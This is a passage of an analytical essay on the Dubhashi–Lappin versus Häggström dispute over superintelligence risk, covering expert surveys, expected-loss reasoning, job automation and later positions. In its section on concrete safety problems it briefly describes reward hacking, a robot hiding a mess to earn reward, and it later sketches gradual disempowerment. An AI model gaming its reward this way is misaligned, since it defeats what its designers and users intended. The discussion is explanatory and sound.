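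| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of such a machine | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |

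The philosophers' conference and the most-cited AI authors differed by only two years on the date of human-level machines, but they differed more on what would follow. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence a lower chance of arriving within 30 years of that date, and on average gave an 8 percent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", against 18 percent in the philosophy group. Dubhashi therefore had some reason to want the groups kept apart, but the separate figures help his case only a little. Someone who held both median views of the most-cited authors would expect a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2050 and a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that. If the second figure does not depend on the date, this implies at least a 25 percent chance of superintelligence by 2080, two decades before the deadline in H2. The estimate is shaky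 because it rests on only 29 replies, but it is nowhere near "exceedingly small".

Much larger surveys now cover only people who publish AI research. Katja Grace, who has led four of them, describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, responded. The median answer gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the median year was 2060.

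The same survey also provides the best evidence for Dubhashi's phrase "gut feelings". Some respondents received a question about the full automation of labour, which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that beat people at every task. The two dates should be close together, because such machines would surely make full automation possible. People who had carefully weighed the evidence would hardly change their answers by 69 years because of the wording. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, experts also have no track record at predicting AGI, so it is hard to tell how well calibrated they are.

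Grace concedes that the answers are rough guesses and probably not reliable forecasts. She defends collecting them because every policy on AI relies on some guess about the future, and because people often claim that nobody in the field is worried. The second reason applies to this dispute because Dubhashi and Lappin had cited "most researchers at the forefront of AI research" in support of their estimate. A survey is the right way to find out what researchers think, though their gut feelings cannot show whether H2 is true.

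The newest survey in the series, from December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents who had published at top conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of these problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, some 28 years earlier. Todd also compared several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), though both had underestimated progress. Dubhashi's preference for working researchers holds up rather well in that comparison, but they erred in the opposite direction from the one he feared.

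### What would count as evidence

Dubhashi rejected probabilities but allowed that one can still ask for evidence, and on evidence he said the situation "is not symmetrical". Progress in science and engineering and what AI can already do would support H2, while a good argument that logic or technology sets some fundamental limit would support H1.

He then reviewed the arguments on the H1 side and found none he could use. Some people had tried to derive limits on AI from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For some problems it grows so fast that no computer could solve every large case exactly. Dubhashi, who had spent much of his career on algorithms, called the theory "very far from being directly relevant to practice". He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, self-driving cars could never have covered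 their thousands of miles, because closely related problems are provably intractable. Theory and practice differ here because the theoretical results usually concern the hardest cases and exact answers, while a car only has to drive well enough on the roads it encounters.

This admission was candid, because it gave up the strongest kind of argument his side could have had. It also put him in an awkward position with O.V., who demands a proven obstacle before he will believe H1. Dubhashi had named such obstacles as the evidence for H1, then said he knew of no convincing ones.

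Dubhashi did not need to hold his own side to such a high standard. H1 is only the claim that people will not reach superintelligence by 2100, which could be true without any fundamental limit, since the work might just take 200 years. Ordinary evidence could also support H1, such as a long stall in progress or research that keeps getting more expensive for smaller gains. Thorstad's later argument that good ideas become harder to find is evidence of this kind, and it is better than anything in Dubhashi's reply.

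His remaining claim was that AI in 2017 was "very far removed" from what H2 requires. He was right, but AI in 2017 would probably have looked narrow and clumsy even if superintelligence were going to arrive in 2080, just as it would if superintelligence were never going to arrive. By Bayes' rule, evidence that was nearly as likely under H2 as under H1 should have moved a reasonable person's odds only slightly.

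Advances are more informative, because AI could easily have stalled after 2017 if H1 were true. Dubhashi's own standard for H2 therefore gives a fairly clear result today. AI systems have gone from labelling images to proving theorems and speeding up AI research, faster than most informed people expected. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was bolder than most, but the score had reached 94 percent by September. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Lifland and colleagues had expected rapid progress all along, but METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic surprised even them. Until then the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers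 before 2029.

None of this proves H2. AI could become excellent at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and then stall for decades on work where nobody can easily tell good from bad. People will judge differently how much more likely these advances are under H2 than under H1, but the ratio should be greater than one. Dubhashi said in 2017 that advances like these were the kind of evidence to look for.

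## Which AI dangers deserve attention first

An unlikely danger may still be worth working on if it is bad enough. In the Facebook discussion that led to Häggström's blog post, someone asked whether Dubhashi and Lappin had considered that H2 might be improbable and still deserve attention, because human survival was at stake. Häggström reports that Dubhashi sarcastically replied that they had not, and that they had also not taken into account "the non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at CERN".

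### The black hole comparison

Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started up its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its high-energy proton collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Häggström thought the comparison with AI failed because physicists had given strong arguments that the collider risk was small, and he named a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. He said that nobody had written a counterpart for AI and that people like Dubhashi had only "an intuitive hunch that the probability is small".

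In their 2008 analysis, Giddings and Mangano considered speculative theories in which space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at short distances, because on standard physics the collider has far too little energy to make a black hole. Even in those theories a tiny black hole should evaporate almost at once, but they assumed it would not. They then looked at cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth for billions of years at energies above the collider's without destroying it. That comparison is not quite enough by itself, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay.

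White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. If trapped black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed many of these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them. In the remaining theories, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine.

The example therefore works against Dubhashi, because physicists ignore the black hole on the strength of an analysis somebody did. A similar paper on AI would be hard to write. Collisions like the collider's have happened countless times in nature, but as far as anyone knows, nature has never produced a superintelligent machine, so there is no evidence comparable to the survival of old stars. Häggström's complaint also applies in the other direction, since nobody had shown that the risk from AI was large.

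Dubhashi then asked whether one must compute a probability for "every possible scenario however crazy" before calling other things more pressing. A few lines later he agreed that superintelligence was logically possible and asked Häggström, "But where is your evidence?" Häggström saw this as a double standard, because Dubhashi wanted evidence that superintelligence was likely but felt no need to show that it was unlikely.

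Dubhashi's question is still a good one. Nobody has time to assess every imaginable disaster, and asking for some evidence first is a sensible way to choose. But he and Lappin had already singled out this scenario and published a judgment of how probable it was, so he could hardly say that assessing it was too much to ask.

### Small probabilities and large losses

The question on Facebook relied on expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. If, for illustration, AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people this century, the expected loss would be 8 million lives. A danger certain to kill 1 million people has an expected loss of 1 million, so by this measure the AI danger is eight times as bad.

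Whether the catastrophe should get the money first depends on how many lives the money would save. Suppose a research programme could lower the catastrophe's probability by a hundredth, from 0.001 to 0.00099. That would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If the same money could save 200,000 people from the other danger, it would do more good there. If the programme could instead lower the probability by a tenth, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and the money would do more good spent on the catastrophe. So someone who accepts the arithmetic can still agree with Dubhashi's priorities, provided nobody knows how to make AI catastrophe much less likely.

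A well-known objection to this reasoning is that tiny probabilities could dominate every decision. Suppose one also counts people who might live in the future, and puts their number at 10 million billion. A 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction then has an expected loss of a million lives, the same as the certain disaster. For an event without precedent, nobody can tell 1 in 10 billion from 1 in 10 trillion, so the decision would depend on an invented number. Anyone who described a terrible enough disaster could claim the whole budget. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a wallet by promising an astronomical reward for it. One could just as easily invent a tiny probability that AI safety research would itself cause the catastrophe.

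This is a strong objection to acting on probabilities that are both tiny and impossible to estimate. It is weak when the probability is 1 percent, since few people would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. The most-cited AI authors gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 8 percent, which was a guess but is far higher than 1 in 10 billion.

The objection is also much weaker if one counts only people alive today, because a 1 in 10 billion chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected loss of less than one life. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) still accepted the argument from future generations but had become less keen on using it in public, because he thought it "unnecessarily roundabout" when AI might within years kill everyone now living.

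### Threats that researchers can assess

Dubhashi and Lappin chose among threats by asking whether we have a good estimate of the risk and understand the underlying science or technology well enough to formulate a response. They thought climate change and CRISPR gene editing, which they described as existential threats, met both conditions. In their view, AI did not meet them because the technology was too immature for anyone to assess the risk credibly or know what to do about it.

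The rule makes sense for large commitments, since a government should not rebuild its economy around a danger that nobody can describe. It works less well for deciding what to study, because the threats people understand least would get the least research, and research is how people come to understand them. A few dozen researchers also cost little compared with a climate policy. Dubhashi and Lappin gave a good reason not to spend billions on superintelligence in 2017, but a weaker reason not to study it.

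### Jobs

Job loss was the danger they wanted governments to act on. They cited reports that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden within a few decades, and they thought highly educated people such as accountants and legal consultants were now at risk too. They also expected AI to widen the gap between the owners of the systems and everyone else. In *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*, Dubhashi discussed three common objections to this economic singularity.

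One objection is that workers displaced by technology have always found other work. Dubhashi answered by citing earlier warnings. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930, though he thought it would be temporary, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener later predicted unemployment that would make the Depression look like a pleasant joke. Dubhashi considered these warnings "a bit ahead of their time" but prescient. This is a poor answer, because warnings that failed for decades support the objection, if anything. His article with Lappin gives a better answer, taken from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. AI is a general-purpose technology that affects many parts of the economy at once, so displaced workers may find fewer untouched sectors to move into.

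Dubhashi also relied on Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US employment is at high risk. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations. They were estimating what machines might become able to do, not forecasting how many jobs would disappear. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the separate tasks within each job and put only 9 percent of US jobs at high risk. The 47 percent estimate also starts from expert judgement, although Dubhashi had dismissed surveys about superintelligence as gut feelings.

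Another objection is that computers will never do some of the things people do. It often draws on Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to explain how, so no programmer can turn the skill into rules. Dubhashi replied that machine learning does not need the rules. DeepMind's programs had learned Atari games from the screen and the score, and Go partly by playing millions of games against themselves. He concluded that "no task will be immune to automation".

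This is his best argument about jobs, but it weakens his position on superintelligence. If no task is immune to automation, machines will eventually design AI systems too, which is the condition Good needed for an intelligence explosion. Dubhashi could answer that narrow programs might each replace one kind of worker without any of them being generally intelligent, or that the last tasks will take centuries to automate. But an economic singularity that eliminated all jobs would also eliminate the jobs of AI researchers.

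Dubhashi came close to conceding the remaining objection, that AI will create new jobs. He reported the economist David Autor's argument that automation also complements human labour and raises demand for it, and described a doctor diagnosing cancer with the help of a digital assistant. He and Lappin had earlier discussed such partnerships, also giving the example of chess, where the strongest player was a team of people using computers. They called these partnerships hopeful in the short to medium term but not an adequate solution.

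Both examples have since become weaker. In his Lund talk *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) recalled that interest in human-computer chess collapsed in the late 2010s, when it became almost impossible to beat an opponent who simply followed the computer's advice. He also described a study in *Nature* in which doctors with access to an AI system diagnosed less accurately than the system alone. The study covered only diagnosis through text, and Häggström said it was far too early to claim that AI had overtaken doctors.

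Dubhashi and Lappin cited reports with forecasts for several decades ahead, so it is too early to judge the claim that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs. Job counts alone also would not show whether Frey and Osborne's figure is right, because employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do.

### Safety work on real systems

Dubhashi thought AI posed risks, but he wrote that people should worry about self-driving cars and other autonomous systems then under development, and that studying these would achieve more than worrying about superintelligence. He quoted the biologist François Jacob, who thought modern science began when people replaced very general questions with modest ones and found that these led to more general answers.

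The model for such work was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, which Dubhashi and Lappin had cited in their article. It uses an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five ways in which a machine-learning system can cause accidents:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depends on seeing no mess. This is reward hacking.
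- It has to learn from very little human feedback, because nobody can check everything it does.
- It tries out something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learns habits in an office that are unsafe on a factory floor.

Engineers can work on each of these problems with existing systems, and the paper argues that discussing them productively does not require extreme scenarios. But the problems persist in more capable machines. The robot that hides the mess and Bostrom's paperclip machine both pursue the goal they were given instead of the one their designers meant, and they differ mainly in how much damage they can do. Dubhashi treated concrete safety research as an alternative to worrying about superintelligence, but some of it addresses the same problem at a smaller scale.

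Dario Amodei, the paper's lead author, has since warned publicly about dangers on a larger scale. He now runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and in 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as its models gain more dangerous capabilities.

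Dubhashi had presented Amodei's kind of research as the sober alternative to worrying about superintelligence, but Amodei evidently saw no need to choose between the two. Amodei's signature does not prove that Häggström was right, since Häggström wrote in 2024 that the heads of the leading AI companies paid "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead.

### The charge of distraction

In 2017, Häggström responded to Steven Pinker's version of the claim that AI catastrophe is a distraction. At the European Parliament on 19 October that year, Pinker argued that the public already had nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global threat might make people give up on the future. Häggström (2017) replied in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* that if the risk is spurious, people should ignore it for that reason, without any theory about an overwhelmed public.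 If the risk is real, he argued, Pinker is advising people to ignore something that may kill everyone, and solving the climate crisis would be worth much less if an AI catastrophe followed. If nobody knows whether it is real, people should discuss it openly and try to find out.

This answers someone who wants no discussion of the risk, but it is a weaker answer to Dubhashi, who cared about where researchers and governments put their effort. A real risk can still be small, so sorting risks into real and spurious is not enough to decide how much effort each one deserves.

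Häggström came closer to Dubhashi's concern in his 2024 essay, which asked whether attention to AI catastrophe takes attention away from present harms such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. It must if the total amount of attention is fixed, but alarm about catastrophe could also make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, including present harms. Häggström cited two early studies. Grunewald found that, by several measures of attention and funding, work on present harms gained substantially in the rest of 2023 after that spring's wave of publicity about extinction risk. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about catastrophic risk were more willing to support action on present harms.

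Häggström did not claim that either study was conclusive, and other AI developments in 2023 could explain Grunewald's result. Neither study was about unemployment, Dubhashi's main concern. But the little evidence available goes against the claim that one worry crowds out the other, so the burden of proof is on people who make that claim.

The two worries may also be less separate than they looked in 2017, because Dubhashi's economic singularity could lead to Häggström's catastrophe. In his Lund talk, Häggström described what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which companies remove people from decisions because machines are cheaper and better, and competitors that refuse go out of business. If this continues throughout society, people eventually lose the ability to steer it, even though no machine has seized power.

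### The 2023 dispute in Gothenburg

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought a similar argument back to Gothenburg, where the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published an opinion article accusing Häggström of scaremongering. *AI*, a 2023 article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine *GU Journal*, names Moa Johansson, an associate professor of data science and AI, as a co-author of the opinion article. Häggström (2023), in *Are large language models intelligent?*, mentions an attack on his views by "three colleagues", probably the same article, but does not name them, so it would be a mistake to assume that Dubhashi was among them.

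Johansson told the magazine that ChatGPT was impressive but nowhere near general intelligence. It worked well because developers had trained it on enormous amounts of text and on people's ratings of its answers. She saw no scientific evidence that language models want to replace humans, and said that making a neural network bigger does not guarantee superintelligence. She wanted people to focus on disinformation, fraud, political influence campaigns and the models' energy use.

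One argument that Häggström's post answers is that language models are only matrix multiplication with coefficients chosen by statistical methods. He wrote that the three colleagues had emphasised the statistics, which he dismissed as a red herring because he saw no reason why setting the coefficients that way should count against intelligence. On matrix multiplication, he replied that his brain consists of atoms, none of which is intelligent, so unintelligent parts can evidently make up an intelligent whole. This refutes the argument about components but does not answer Johansson's point about scale, because showing that a network could be intelligent does not show that a larger one will be superintelligent.

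Both wanted legislation. Johansson supported the European Union's AI Act, then in preparation, and wanted companies to take responsibility for their products. GU Journal reports that Häggström expected the Act to be out of date before it took effect and wanted an international agreement banning the development of superhuman AI indefinitely, with rules as strict as those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

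### Where the three men stand

Häggström had not always wanted a ban. In March 2023 he wrote that he was having "a change of heart" about halting or slowing AI (Häggström, 2023). He still thought regulation was precarious because countries and companies are racing one another, but technical solutions now seemed just as precarious to him, and he thought regulation might buy time to find them. The same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He told GU Journal that human-level AI might be 20 or 30 years away but would most likely arrive within a decade. In 2017 he had said he had no strong opinion on whether superintelligence was achievable by 2100.

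He has maintained this position. In Lund in May 2025, he ranked AI above climate change as the largest and most urgent issue facing humanity and called for an emergency brake on the most powerful systems so that safety research could catch up. In January 2026, the Swedish culture magazine Opulens published his essay demanding forceful intervention against the race to superintelligence. The writer Patrik Stigsson published a reply disagreeing with him three weeks later.

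Dubhashi has written much less on the subject. In 2021 he still regarded superintelligence as possible in principle but speculative, and thought it bordered on irresponsible to call AI a more imminent existential threat than climate change, for which scientists have precise projections. He was more welcoming to Stuart Russell's proposed research on keeping machines under human control, which he saw as part of a new, more practical interest in safety. Dubhashi (2022), in *Can Universities Combat the 'Wrong Kind of AI'?*, returned to jobs, criticising an excessive focus on automation. He urged people to consider how AI was affecting existing jobs as well as which ones it might eliminate, and wanted universities to lead the resistance.

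He appears to have published nothing on superintelligence since then. Chalmers's list of his publications includes a short 2025 paper he co-wrote, "Verification and Learning for Assured Autonomy". Assured autonomy means guaranteeing that a self-directed system, such as a driverless car, will behave safely, and verification means checking mathematically that it meets its specification. This is the kind of safety work he recommended in 2017. The paper doesn't show what he now thinks about Häggström's question, and he may have changed his mind without saying so in print.

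Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025) announced Lappin's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, which separates "imagined dangers" from real ones, much as the title of the 2017 article did. According to his publisher Taylor & Francis's summary, *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, Lappin sets aside fears of superintelligence because they do not reflect how current systems work. In 2017 he and Dubhashi concentrated on jobs, but he now also lists disinformation, biased decisions, environmental damage and the power of a few large companies. He notes that technology companies produced 32 major machine-learning models in 2022, while universities produced only three. He wants international regulation of these companies, payment for the copyright holders whose work they use, and public investment in other forms of employment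 for people who lose their jobs to AI.
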